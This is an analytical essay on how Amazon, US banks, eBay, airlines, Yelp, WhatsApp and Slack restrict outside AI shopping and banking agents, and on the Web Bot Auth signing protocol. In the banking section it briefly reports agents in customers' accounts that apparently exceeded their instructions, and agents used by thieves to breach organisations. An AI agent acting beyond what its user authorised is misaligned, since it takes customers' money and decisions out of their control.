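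The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a joint brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, was concerned about journalists and researchers who study online platforms with scrapers and browser extensions. They often rely on volunteers who give these tools access to their own accounts. If a platform could make such a study violate the CFAA by objecting to it, the platform could block investigations of itself. This may be the best reason to read the Act narrowly, because it doesn't depend on whether Perplexity behaved well.

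These arguments establish that a customer may delegate her shopping without her or Perplexity committing a crime, but not that Amazon has to accept her agent's order. A shop can refuse many customers for commercial reasons, and Amazon was soon refusing agents without a court's help.

### Amazon's block of Muse

In September 2026, Meta introduced Muse, an AI agent for everyday tasks such as sending emails and booking flights. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Amazon asked Meta to keep Muse away from its store, and Meta refused. Amazon had blocked the agent by September 20, ten days after the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the Perplexity case. According to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026), Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency.

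People who try to use Muse on Amazon now see a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violates Amazon's terms, "which our customers have agreed to". Amazon is invoking its contract with customers, which the Ninth Circuit had said it could still enforce. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

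The court's decision left Amazon free to block Perplexity's agent by technical means. It had ruled that Perplexity probably wasn't hacking, but not that Amazon must serve Perplexity's users. The court had worried that an injunction would reduce consumer choice. For customers who want an agent to do their shopping, a successful technical block reduces it in the same way, without a judge weighing the harm first.

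A technical block is harder to maintain than an injunction. A court order would have bound Perplexity however it redesigned Comet, while Amazon's engineers have to recognise each new version. The August 2025 block lasted a day at most. The Muse message shows that Amazon can detect at least some of the agent's visits, but not how many others get through. Much may depend on whether Meta respects the block. It refused a request, but as a large company it would be easy to sue, and it can't be sure that a court would treat Muse as it treated Comet. The Ninth Circuit never decided whether a customer's permission is enough, so Power Ventures remains a legal risk for any company whose own servers contact Amazon.

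Amazon had earlier tried a much weaker measure against OpenAI. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* reports that Amazon added two OpenAI crawlers, including ChatGPT-User, to its robots.txt file, which OpenAI could legally ignore.

These measures are unlikely to cost Amazon many sales for now. Kitson notes that people mostly use agents to research products and then decide for themselves what to buy. If more of them let agents make the purchase too, Amazon will have to weigh the orders it loses by blocking agents against the advertising revenue it would lose by allowing them.

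### Amazon's own agents

Amazon does not object to shopping by software in general. In May 2026 it replaced Rufus, its shopping chatbot, with Alexa for Shopping, which can answer queries typed into the main search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Amazon also offers Buy for Me, which uses an AI agent to buy from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers.

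The Information reports that some retailers believe Amazon uses bots or scrapers to collect their product listings, and that the results have sometimes been out of date. Amazon says Buy for Me is an experiment meant to bring sellers new customers, and any retailer can opt out, according to the company. Many websites have blocked other companies' shopping agents as bots, and most AI and commerce firms have largely given up on agents that browse and buy as a person would.

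Amazon looks inconsistent because Buy for Me sells other retailers' goods without their prior consent, while Amazon expects other companies' agents to get its consent before they enter its store. However, Amazon says it will leave a retailer alone when asked, whereas Perplexity and Meta carried on after Amazon objected. If they had followed Amazon's opt-out rule, Comet and Muse would have stayed out of the store. But an opt-out rule puts the work on the retailer. A small shop must first notice that Amazon's agent is selling its goods, perhaps when a customer complains about an old price, and then find out how to stop it.

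Amazon also appears to have tightened its own rules in 2026. FashionUnited reports that from March 4 all AI agents had to identify themselves to access data on the site. Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026* announces a new agent policy as part of its contract with sellers, so the change may have applied mainly to software that sellers use. Kitson reports that Amazon doesn't allow outside agents into its store at all, so identifying itself would do little to help a shopping agent get in.

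### Whether shopping was ever a human-only channel

When a customer orders a vacuum filter, Amazon needs to know that someone with the right to use the card has agreed to pay, but it doesn't need the order to show what the customer thinks. A customer who gives an agent clear instructions has agreed to pay, and Amazon relies on the same kind of agreement when its Buy for Me feature orders from another shop. A security check before an unusually large purchase would reduce the risk that an agent has misunderstood the customer, without keeping agents out of the store.

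Other parts of the store, including reviews and advertising, depend on people. If an agent opens ten product pages that the customer never sees, sellers may pay for ad clicks that no person made, and Amazon's record of the customer's interests becomes less accurate.

Amazon could handle the advertising problem by not charging sellers for clicks made by agents. This would require agents to identify themselves, which they would be more likely to do if Amazon let them shop. Amazon would also earn less from advertising, which may be why it prefers to keep agents out.

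## Banks: refusing agents that log in as the customer

A bank customer may never recover money that leaves her account, whereas a shop can usually take back a mistaken order. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, confirmed that it blocks outside AI agents from customers' accounts. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on October 13 that letting in any outside agent was too risky for clients and for the bank. "You don't want rogue agents," he said (Hong, 2026). Later that week Rick Wurster, chief executive of Charles Schwab, a large US brokerage, confirmed that his firm also blocks them.

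On the same call, JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents use shared passwords and screen scraping to move money, which he called insecure, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026). He also warned that customers who share their passwords could be liable for what an agent then does. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the bank blocks some services that allow this sharing and is working on a safer way to admit agents.

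Other large banks have similar limits. Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, and Bank of America's chief executive wants a person to take part in authorising any outgoing payment, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026).

### How often agents try to get in

The blocks seem to have stopped only a small number of visits so far. Cohen (2026) reports in *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* that, according to Wurster, Schwab might see a particular agent try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week, which is very few for a firm that holds $13.3 trillion of clients' assets. Wurster concludes that few clients want to give agents their passwords. However, Schwab can count only the agents it recognises, and an agent in a customer's own browser may look like the customer. PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon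 Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which a large minority of consumers (35%) would let an agent reach their saved payment credentials.

There is little public evidence of harm. Axios reported on October 22 that major US banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to have exceeded their instructions and some had contacted the banks' call centres. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Hong also describes a criminal campaign in which three AI agents allegedly helped breach at least 27 organisations and steal over 600,000 card records. Thieves were using those agents, so a rule about customers' own agents would hardly have affected them. The banks' case therefore depends mostly on what an agent with a customer's password could do.

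### Passwords and limited tokens

Banks let software move a customer's money. A standing order pays her rent automatically every month, and the bank has a record that she authorised it. When an agent logs in as her, the bank knows only that somebody had the right password. It can't tell whether she asked for a particular payment or the agent misunderstood her.

A customer may want an agent only to warn her when her balance is low. If she gives it her password, it can also see her mortgage, change her address or send her savings to a new payee, though the bank may ask for a code from her phone before some of these steps. To cut the agent off, she has to change the password. If the agent's developer stores the password, thieves could also steal it from there.

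A limited access token avoids most of these problems. The developer sends the customer to the bank's page, where she logs in and chooses which accounts to share and for what purpose. The bank then gives the developer a token, a long code that stands for that permission, and checks it each time the developer's software makes a request. A token for reading balances doesn't authorise transfers. The bank knows which company holds the token, and the customer can cancel it without changing her password. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* sets comparable limits for the bank's data-sharing service, covering what information an outside company receives, what the company may use it for, and how the customer can end the arrangement.

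Tokens can't prevent every mistake. An agent with permission to pay bills of up to $200 could still send $180 to the wrong electrician. But the customer would know the most she could lose on one payment, and the bank would know which company's agent made it.

Several financial firms give outside AI tools some approved access, including Schwab, the German bank and investment platform Scalable Capital, and the US brokerage Robinhood. They differ mainly in whether the tools can move money. Schwab uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools.

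| Firm | What approved outside tools can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Read data that customers share through open-banking providers | Outside agents can't act on retail accounts |
| Schwab | Read account data; some clients also trade through AI models | No moving money |
| Scalable Capital | Analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades | Customer approves trades; no payments or withdrawals |
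| Robinhood | Trade shares and make credit card purchases | Customer needn't approve each transaction |

Users of Meta's Muse can already connect their bank accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data from banks to apps, and then ask the agent about balances and spending. JPMorgan says it supports this kind of data sharing. But Muse has no comparable way to pay a bill from a customer's JPMorgan account.

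### Who bears the loss

If a thief steals a customer's login and empties her account, US law usually makes the bank bear most of the loss. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, can limit her loss to $50 if she reports the theft quickly. The limit doesn't cover transfers by someone she gave access to, unless she has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. A woman who lends her nephew her card and PIN bears the loss if he withdraws more than she agreed to. This exception is presumably why Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, writes that Regulation E turns a shared password into a "liability transfer".

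Regulators wrote the exception with people like the nephew in mind, and it may not cover software. The Ninth Circuit took the view that the user of a shopping agent is the one who accesses Amazon. That would suggest that a customer whose agent logs in to a bank is the one who accesses the account, but the court was interpreting a different law.

Banks have tried to settle in their contracts who is responsible for an agent's transactions. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) describes its new terms on outside AI tools, effective November 24, as a clarification. According to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, the terms treat an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Citi went further and made customers responsible even for losses after someone hacks their agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행,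 AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

Citi's terms are more convincing when an agent misreads a bill and pays $4,000 instead of $400 than when a thief steals the customer's password from the agent's developer. In the first case, the customer chose the agent and the bank had no way to see her instructions. In the second, she never gave the thief permission to do anything. Citi may find it hard to enforce its terms there, because the 1978 Act doesn't let a contract take away the protections it gives consumers.

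In both outcomes the developer bears none of the loss, although it is better placed than the customer or the bank to prevent the agent's mistakes. No US federal law fully settles how developers, businesses and users should share such losses, according to 财联社. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI labs should not receive immunity. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect disputes over agents' transactions to test consumer protection law. California is examining whether banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

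### Budgeting apps and the customer's password

Banks had much the same argument with budgeting apps. An app such as Mint, launched in 2007, showed a customer all her accounts on one page. Most banks offered no API for this, so the app asked for her passwords and collected the figures by screen scraping. Companies called data aggregators, including Yodlee and later Plaid, did this for many apps.

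In late 2015 several large US banks interrupted the aggregators' logins. Customers still wanted the apps, and many could connect them only by sharing a password. Plaid, one of the aggregators, later paid $58 million to settle claims that it had taken more data than it needed and had collected customers' logins through pages that looked like their banks' own. It denied wrongdoing. In his April 2016 letter to shareholders, Dimon warned that if a rogue employee at an aggregator used a customer's password to steal from her, the customer would bear the loss, not the bank. He and Barnum said nearly the same about agents ten years later.

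Under the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, which has applied since January 2018, a bank must let licensed companies reach a customer's account if she agrees. More detailed rules from September 2019 require an interface through which those companies identify themselves to the bank. Banks can't insist on a contract first, which in practice rules out a fee for the basic service. The directive treats reading an account and starting a payment as separate services. If a payment goes out without the customer's authorisation, her bank refunds her and can then recover the money from the payment company if it was responsible.

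In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on a replacement for the 2018 directive, which remains in force until the new rules apply. The replacement keeps the duty to provide access and adds a dashboard where customers can see and withdraw their permissions. Neither set of rules gives an agent a right to log in as the customer, but a licensed developer could use the interface to start payments, which Muse can't do through its Plaid connection.

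The United States has moved more slowly. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took until October 2024 to finish a rule implementing it. The rule required banks to offer an interface for companies that customers had authorised, and it barred them from charging for access. The largest banks had until April 2026 to comply. A banking group sued at once, and in 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, decided to reconsider the rule, including the ban on fees. In October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky blocked enforcement until the bureau finished reconsidering it. At the start of 2026, US banks therefore had no enforceable duty under the rule to provide an interface or to make access free. Even in full force, the rule would have covered access to data and would not have given agents a general right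 to make payments.

### What JPMorgan charges for

JPMorgan had built an interface for aggregators, and in July 2025 it told them they would have to pay to use it. According to an internal memo that the press obtained that month, aggregators made 1.89 billion requests in June alone. Only 13% came from customers making transactions, a figure that PYMNTS also cites.

Those other requests may still have been useful. An app that warns a customer about a low balance has to check while she is asleep, and she probably wants it to. But each check costs the bank something, and an aggregator that pays nothing has little reason to check twice a day instead of twenty times. A modest fee would encourage it to check less often. Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan in September 2025. By November, the aggregators behind more than 95% of the requests had signed contracts to pay the bank.

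The history of the budgeting apps supports the view that when banks refuse software and offer no alternative, it logs in with customers' passwords. The banks' silence about APIs didn't stop the apps, and blocking their logins only interrupted them. The agents Axios described were in the same position, because their users wanted them to act on accounts and could give them only a login.

There is also good evidence that an interface draws some of this traffic back. Aggregators use JPMorgan's interface heavily, as the 1.89 billion requests show, but it is unclear how many of those requests replaced password logins. Muse gets its users' balances through Plaid, and Wurster says that trading at Schwab through AI models and APIs is growing. The change is incomplete, since JPMorgan still has to block services that share passwords. Unlike the read-only connections, those services can move money.

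### Fees and competition

A bank that sets the price of access can also use that price against competitors. JPMorgan's own app pays no fee to show a customer her balance. A rival budgeting app has to pay an aggregator, which has to pay JPMorgan, so a high enough fee could make the rival's free version unprofitable. The 2024 rule would have prevented this by banning fees, but banks would then have had to pay for however many requests the aggregators chose to send. A regulated fee tied to the cost of each request would address both problems better than a ban or a price the bank sets.

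Banks may have a stronger motive to keep out agents that can move money. Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that agents could keep comparing interest rates and move customers' cash to wherever it earned most. The average US current account pays about 0.1%, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3 to 5%. A customer who moved $10,000 would earn at least $320 more a year, and her bank would lose cheap funding for loans. Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called the worry completely exaggerated because customers can already move their money online in a few minutes. But most of them evidently don't, and an agent would remove the small effort that stops them.

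A shared password would be a bad way to give an agent access even if no bank stood to lose a deposit, so the security concerns need not be a pretext. But Colliander (2026) notes in *Bankerna* that several big banks tightened their terms on outside agents while building their own AI assistants. Beliūnas had predicted that banks would block unidentified agents, build their own and later sell access. He says they have done the first two and are negotiating the third. He also reports that some of the banks that block agents are helping to design Meta's proposed standard for identifying them. If the banks agree to sell only read-only access, a customer who wants an outside agent to pay her bills will still have a reason to give it her password.

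## eBay, Yelp, WhatsApp and Slack: written rules on agents and APIs

Companies other than banks also address AI agents in their contracts. Between May 2025 and November 2026, Slack, WhatsApp, eBay and United Airlines all changed their terms to limit what outside AI tools could do, and Yelp treated agents as covered by its general ban on automated access. Most of these rules exempt software that the platform approves, so their effect depends largely on who can get approval and what it costs.

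### eBay's clause on buy-for-me agents

eBay posted a new user agreement on January 20, 2026, and it took effect for existing users on February 20. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*, compared it with the previous version. The old agreement already forbade users to access eBay with any robot, scraper or "other automated means" without eBay's express permission. The new one adds some examples in brackets: buy-for-me agents, bots driven by large language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review".

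The old wording was already broad enough to cover an AI agent, so the new wording may add no restrictions. But it makes clear that the clause covers an assistant in a customer's own browser as well as crawlers.

eBay's rule applies even when a person reviews the order, though the phrase about human review makes it sound narrower. If an agent finds a second-hand camera, puts it in the basket and waits for its user to place the order, it has still used the site by automated means, which the clause forbids "for any purpose". The breadth of the ban suggests that eBay is concerned about more than unreviewed orders.

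eBay said in a statement that its rules keep interactions "predictable and safe" and let it apply safeguards and usage limits (Mingas, 2026, *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*). It had added almost the same ban to its robots.txt file by early December 2025. Modern Retail (2025) reported then that the policy was recent, because a copy of the file dated October 6 didn't contain it. According to Mingas, eBay uses a separate file for its shopping-cart section to tell every automated agent except Google's shopping bot to stay out. These files are only advisory, as Modern Retail points out. The user agreement, however, is a contract that gives eBay grounds to sue a customer or, more plausibly, to suspend her account.

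eBay probably makes an exception for Google because Google's shopping results bring in buyers. Safety doesn't fully explain the exception, since Google's bot is as automated as any other. In May 2025, eBay launched its own shopping agent, which recommends products, and PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents* describes an assistant that suggests replies for sellers to send when buyers ask questions. In the month eBay posted the new agreement, its global head of product, Avritti Khandurie Mittal, predicted that agents would "execute complex cross-border transactions end-to-end". eBay evidently expects agents to shop and wants to choose which ones, but the clause doesn't specify how an agent's developer could get permission.

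### Delta and United

By October 2026, Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets for their users, according to reporting by The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). The quoted passage gives no reason for the policy.

United gave a fuller explanation on November 11 in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (United Airlines, 2026). *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) calls the restriction the first by a US airline, although Delta had apparently been turning agents away since at least mid-October. United's first reason is security. A customer who gives an assistant her password may expose private information, and the assistant may buy the wrong ticket, change her account or spend her frequent-flyer miles.

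Its second reason is that agents could break federal aviation rules. At check-in, a human has to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. This is a good reason to require a person, because an agent can't check what its user packed. But it applies to only one step of check-in, so an agent could still book the flight and leave the passenger to answer the question about her bags later.

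United's restrictions also apply to travel agencies and to the aggregators that collect fares from many airlines, because otherwise a software agent that couldn't use United's site could buy the same seat from an online agency. United said it was changing its booking, ticketing and distribution policies to prevent this. The rules for agencies may be easier to enforce than the rules for passengers, because an agency that ignores them could lose the right to sell United's tickets.

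Southern (2026) reports in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that United's updated terms let search engines index its public pages but require AI agents to have written permission. The terms also forbid grounding, which means using United's data as the source for an AI system's answers. A chatbot therefore may not use United's page on baggage fees to tell a passenger what her suitcase will cost, although a search engine may list that page.

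### Yelp's paid licence

Yelp, which publishes customers' reviews of local businesses, forbids anyone to use an automated device to retrieve, copy or index its content "except as expressly permitted by Yelp". ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, quotes this wording from terms dated October 1, 2025. A year later Yelp said that it admits only AI agents that pay for its data licence, according to the report on Slashdot.

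OpenAI had bought a licence from Yelp in July 2026. Axios' *Yelp partners with ChatGPT to surface reviews* (2026) reports that the licence lets ChatGPT show Yelp's reviews, ratings and photos alongside Yelp's name and links, though OpenAI decides how they look. The companies didn't disclose the price, and Yelp can still sell licences to OpenAI's competitors. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that Yelp's position may be about price rather than principle.

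Readers value Yelp's reviews because customers wrote them, and Axios describes the company as betting that human reviews will become more valuable as AI-generated text spreads. But the licence mostly covers reading reviews, and a ChatGPT summary of thirty restaurant reviews still reports the opinions of thirty diners. The licence therefore protects Yelp's income from the reviews but does little to keep fake ones out.

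The licence could reduce the number of new reviews. Diners who get Yelp's ratings from ChatGPT may never visit Yelp, which makes them unlikely to write reviews. Yelp's chief executive, Jeremy Stoppelman, argues that showing its content elsewhere strengthens the brand. But Yelp once licensed content to Google, then spent years in conflict with it over local search, and is now suing the company.

Yelp also planned to let ChatGPT users ask local businesses for quotes, which raises a different problem because each request takes up somebody's time. A homeowner who fills in forms by hand might ask three roofers for a price. Software could ask thirty just as easily, and each roofer would prepare an estimate for a job he had little chance of getting. A limit on requests per customer would help, but a licence fee would help only if it rose with the number of requests.

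### Accidental blocks

Some agents fail on sites that have announced no rule against them. Users told The Verge that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, and The Verge took this as a sign that companies might be quietly blocking them. The failures could also be unintended, since Neely notes that some agents set off defences built against scrapers and fraud. When a task fails, the user can't tell whether the site meant to block the agent.

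A site may block even an agent it has approved. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy have agreed to let Meta's agent, Muse, shop on their sites. But the people at Walmart who sign a partnership with Meta don't run Walmart's bot detection, which can block Muse by accident if it doesn't recognise the agent. Walmart would then lose a sale that the partnership was meant to bring. To avoid this, the retailer needs a reliable way to recognise approved agents. A user-agent string isn't reliable because other bots can easily copy it.

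Neely warns that people may suffer too, because sites that tighten their defences against agents will require more visitors to prove they are human.

### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Meta complained when Amazon and others blocked Muse. Neely summarises Meta's response as saying that a site that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. But Meta itself refused access on WhatsApp, which it owns.

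The WhatsApp for Business API lets a company connect its own software to WhatsApp, so that an airline, for example, can send boarding passes and answer passengers' questions. Its terms did not restrict general-purpose AI assistants until October 15, 2025, when Meta banned them from the API. People had been able to add ChatGPT as a contact and send it questions. Neowin reports that the ban shut out ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and that Meta said it wanted to reserve the API for other types of business. SCL (2026) noted in February that Meta AI, the company's own assistant, had been the only one on WhatsApp since January.

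The ban didn't protect a human-only channel. A person who writes to ChatGPT knows that software will answer, and businesses were already using the API to send automated messages. Meta has also said that chatbots strain systems not designed for them. This reason is more serious, because a general-purpose assistant may exchange far more messages than an airline does. It would justify limiting messages or charging for them, but doesn't by itself justify excluding every competitor.

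Competition authorities intervened within months. In December 2025, Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy, and Brazil's opened a case in January 2026. The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, began an investigation in December and told Meta in February that it might impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply during an investigation. A Meta spokesperson replied that the Commission "incorrectly assumes" the API is "a key distribution channel for these chatbots" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

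On March 4, Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee. In April, the Commission took the preliminary view that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. It also extended its case to Italy, which it had previously left to the Italian authority, according to PPC Land (2026). After a hearing in May, it ordered Meta on June 9 to restore free access within five working days.

The European Commission based the order on two provisional findings, described in *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The first is that Meta has held a dominant position in consumer messaging in the European Economic Area since at least January 2023 and has abused it by closing infrastructure it had developed for outsiders and opened to them. The second is that the harm could become irreparable before the investigation ends because the market for AI assistants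 is growing so quickly. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

Meta must keep access free until the Commission reaches a final decision, which has no legal deadline. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. Meta said it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Ordered by EU to Halt WhatsApp Curbs on AI Rivals* (2026).

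Meta has a point about distribution, since anyone can install ChatGPT's own app in a minute or two. But that is less help to a little-known new company. The Commission was especially concerned about such entrants, and Meta AI would have faced no rivals on WhatsApp while they tried to find an audience. Requiring free access is harder to defend as a permanent rule. As with banks' interfaces, a cost-based charge would be fairer than making Meta pay for any extra capacity. The Commission hasn't ruled that out for its final decision.

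### Slack's limits on copying messages

Slack, the workplace messaging service, changed its API terms on May 29, 2025. The new terms applied immediately to new apps and from June 30 to existing ones. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) names the Slack Marketplace, the company's app store, as the only proper channel for selling apps built on the API. It says the changes protect customers' data and strengthen security.

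The restrictions on data mattered more to AI companies. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports that the terms prohibit exporting data in bulk, keeping lasting copies or indexes of it, and using it in large language models. Salesforce, a business software company, owns Slack. The article adds that many customers had relied on outside apps to copy and index their Slack messages.

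One such app was Glean, an AI search tool. If an employee asks why her company changed suppliers, the answer may be split between a Slack conversation and an email. Glean can answer quickly because it has already copied both into an index, as a search engine does with web pages. Under the new terms, it can no longer keep Slack data for long, as the security news site teiss reported. Glean told customers that the change would hamper their use of their own data with the AI product they had chosen.

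Slack has a fair security argument against lasting copies of messages. If a manager deletes a message about someone's salary, or removes an employee from a private channel, an outside index may keep showing the old text until it updates. In October 2025 Slack announced the limited release of a Real-Time Search API, which lets approved outside software query messages when a user asks a question. Slack (2025) says the API's terms address temporary caching, so software can hold results briefly. Searching live should reduce the problem of stale copies.

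But it also makes Glean dependent on Slack's search. If Slack's search misses the conversation about the supplier, Glean can't find it either. Slack sells AI search too, and its own product isn't subject to these API limits. The rule may still be good for security even though it weakens a competitor, but Slack's customers can't easily judge how much of it was necessary.

The distribution rules don't apply to apps that a company builds for its own use, and customers themselves are now allowed to use another interface, the Data Access API. A large employer with good programmers can therefore build some of the tools that a small one would have bought. These allowances fit the security argument reasonably well, because the data stays with the company that owns it, though an employer's own tool isn't necessarily safer than Glean's.

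### Twitter and Reddit in 2023

The best-known API restrictions came earlier and took the form of prices. Willems (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reversing 20 Years of Progress Toward an Open Internet*, recalls that many platforms once offered APIs cheaply or free to hobbyists and researchers. In early 2023 Twitter, now X, banned outside apps for reading it, such as Tweetbot, and replaced most free access with plans that started at $100 a month. Reddit began charging for heavy use that July. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year and shut the app down. Thousands of Reddit's communities closed temporarily in protest. Researchers also lost tools. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, argued that a fee and an identity check would drive out scam bots, but Twitter kept a free plan for programs that only posted, so the fees mainly affected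 software that read posts. Whether automated accounts declined is hard to say, partly because the outsiders who used to count them had lost their cheap data. X has long required bot accounts that use its API to state what they are and who runs them, and Reddit has long required programs that use its API to register and send an honest user-agent string. An agent that posts through either site's ordinary pages doesn't use the API, where developers agree to these conditions.

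### The reasons platforms give

Platforms mostly justify these rules on security grounds. They rarely mention protecting human participation, though that would be the natural reason to keep agents out of a human-only channel.

| Platform | Reason given | Kind of reason | Software that keeps access |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Safe, predictable interactions; usage limits | Security, load | eBay's own agent; Google's bot in carts |
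| United | Exposed passwords, unintended purchases, check-in rules | Security, human participation | Agents with written permission |
| Yelp | Agents must pay for its data | Revenue | Licensees, including OpenAI |
| WhatsApp | API meant for other businesses; strain on systems | Load | Meta AI; rivals in Europe under the June order |
| Slack | Protection of customers' data | Security | Slack's own AI search; customers' internal apps; approved apps within limits |

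eBay mentions human review in its clause, but it also bans agents whose users do review their orders. United needs a person for one question at check-in. Yelp and Reddit both depend on what people write, yet Yelp's licence and Reddit's prices mainly control who may read it.

Revenue probably matters more than the table suggests, since companies have little reason to advertise it as a motive. A stated concern can be tested by asking whether the platform would admit an agent that addressed it. Slack partly passes, because software that searches live and keeps no lasting copy can get access. Meta let its competitors back in for a fee. That would fit a concern about load if the fee reflected the cost of carrying their messages, but the Commission considered it effectively a ban. eBay's clause sets no conditions that an agent could meet.

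Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, objects to leaving such decisions to platforms. He wants people to have a legal right to reach their data and the services they depend on with whatever software they choose. Boulos is head of policy at Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents, so his employer would benefit from such a right. He argues that competition law can't secure it because that law corrects only the abuses of monopolies, whereas companies across the industry routinely refuse access. The WhatsApp case supports his argument. The Commission could act because it considered Meta dominant in messaging, and it would have trouble saying the same of Yelp, or of an airline whose passengers can choose another.

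A general right of access would put other people's data at risk. Boulos praises the ACCESS Act, a US Senate bill that would make large platforms build interfaces through which a user's agent could examine and remove the data they hold about her. He notes that senators first drafted it in response to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without authorisation. The firm got much of it through an app that used Facebook's API, and most of the people affected had never installed the app but were friends of people who had. An employee who connects an agent to Slack also gives it her colleagues' messages, so her permission alone isn't enough to determine what the agent may copy.

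## Web Bot Auth: asking agents to identify themselves

A site that admits some agents and refuses others has to tell them apart. Web Bot Auth, a protocol that Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, lets an agent attach a cryptographic signature to its requests so a site can check where they come from. By late 2026 OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta were signing at least some of their agents' requests. Signatures are hard to forge, but agents don't have to use them, and a signature gives the site no information about the person the agent is working for.

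### What a user-agent string can't show

Sites have long relied on the user-agent string to identify bots, but any program can copy it. Google's Gary Illyes says it takes 30 seconds to fake Googlebot, the company's search crawler (Rijo, 2026). A site that lets in every visitor calling itself Googlebot can therefore let in impostors.

The string can also mislead when nobody means to deceive. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of the protocol, notes that an agent may run on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Its operator may also want the site to know that it is an agent, but one short string can't easily serve both purposes.

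Network addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, where customers share addresses and the cloud company reassigns them. A list of one agent's addresses therefore soon goes out of date. An agent's operator could instead agree on a secret code with each site, as GSA did with the organisations that used its comment API. That works for a few partners but not for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

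### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The private key makes signatures. The public key can only check them, so its owner can safely publish it.

Suppose a company runs a software agent that arranges travel, and a customer asks it to find a hotel room. The company has published its public key in a file at a fixed location on its domain. When the agent requests a page from the hotel's site, it adds three fields to the request. The first gives the location of the key file. The second lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and the times the signature was created and will expire. The third contains the signature, which must cover at least the hotel's domain name or the full address of the page, so a signature made for this hotel won't work on another hotel's site.

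The hotel's server, or a company such as Cloudflare that filters traffic for it, downloads the key file and checks that the signature matches the request and hasn't expired. It can keep a copy of the file for later visits. If the download fails, the hotel can't check the signature. Meunier and Major advise treating that separately from an invalid signature, because a broken server isn't evidence of dishonesty.

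The hotel then applies its own policy, which the protocol does not set. It might let this company's agents search for rooms, limit how often they search, or block them.

The expiry time limits the damage if somebody copies a signature. A signature that covers only the hotel's domain name is valid for any page on the site until it expires. The draft recommends a lifetime of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare recommends about a minute, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. If somebody steals the private key, the company can only remove the matching public key from its file, and sites will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the file. The sample file in the draft lets sites keep a copy for a day.

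By default the signature doesn't cover the body of a message, which holds whatever the agent is submitting. If an agent filed a public comment, the government agency receiving it could check whose key the agent had used, but not whether the text had changed on the way. An operator can fix this by signing a digest, a short code calculated from the text. Meunier and Major didn't require this because most automated requests only fetch pages.

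### What a valid signature proves

According to the draft, a valid signature shows only that the sender held a key published at a particular URL. It does not show "who operates the Agent", whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request.

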